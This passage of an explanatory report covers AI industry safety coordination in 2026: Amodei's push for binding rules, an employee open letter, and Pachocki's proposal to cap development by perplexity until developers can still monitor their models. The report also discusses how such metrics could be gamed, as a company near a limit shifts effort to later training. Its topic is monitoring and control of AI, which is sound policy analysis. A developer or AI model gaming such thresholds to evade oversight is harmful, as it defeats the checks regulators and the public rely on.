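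Amodei has long hoped that good practice will spread through competition. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's policies attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those policies. In the evaluators' case, OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise within months, but apparently in a weaker form. Amodei also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

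He now says voluntary action is not enough, because a single company that backs out of its commitments can endanger the public. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on the same problem. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the text. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development together, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

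Congress could bind American companies, and OpenAI also says it wants compulsory national rules based on capability, but the politics are difficult. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised Amodei's first essay, but that his legislative proposals met a cool reception outside Anthropic. President Trump opposes broad restrictions and has warned that China could catch up. By contrast, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

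On China, Amodei proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft. A longer lead would give American companies more time to be careful but would not make them use it, which is presumably why he wants the speed limit in the same law.

### Whether anyone can measure a threshold

A condition needs a measurement that rivals and regulators will accept. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they reach some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Eight days later OpenAI adopted the idea and said the test for passing the first limit should be whether developers can still monitor their models.

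A score has an advantage over a list of dangerous tasks because a developer can calculate it before anyone knows what a model can do. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once the company moved to a model with a score of about 0.76. OpenAI expects further important abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and it has not proposed that range as the limit. Pachocki gave neither a first limit nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

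Pachocki lists the main weaknesses himself. Developers test on different data, the score does not correspond to particular tasks, and reasoning at length makes a model more capable without improving its score. The last weakness is serious because a limit set a little below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have let through every model up to GPT-5.2, which scored about the same. A company near the limit could put its effort into the later stages of training instead. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) also points out that outsiders cannot check OpenAI's figures, because the figures come from tests on the company's private code. A shared test set held by someone other than the developers would solve that problem but not the one with reasoning.

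Tests of specific abilities measure the potential for harm more directly, but their results are also uncertain. Anthropic reversed its judgement on its own research threshold within a day. Faster progress adds to the uncertainty because results go out of date sooner. During a thorough test that takes three months, the frontier moves 2.5 points at the slower pace and 10 at the faster.

OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a workable rule for such cases, which is to treat doubt as a reason to wait. In August, its tests could not rule out that the model was at the Critical level, and the company tightened its controls straight away without waiting for confirmation. This rule requires less exact measurement than one that demands proof of danger before acting, though it will sometimes hold back a safe model.
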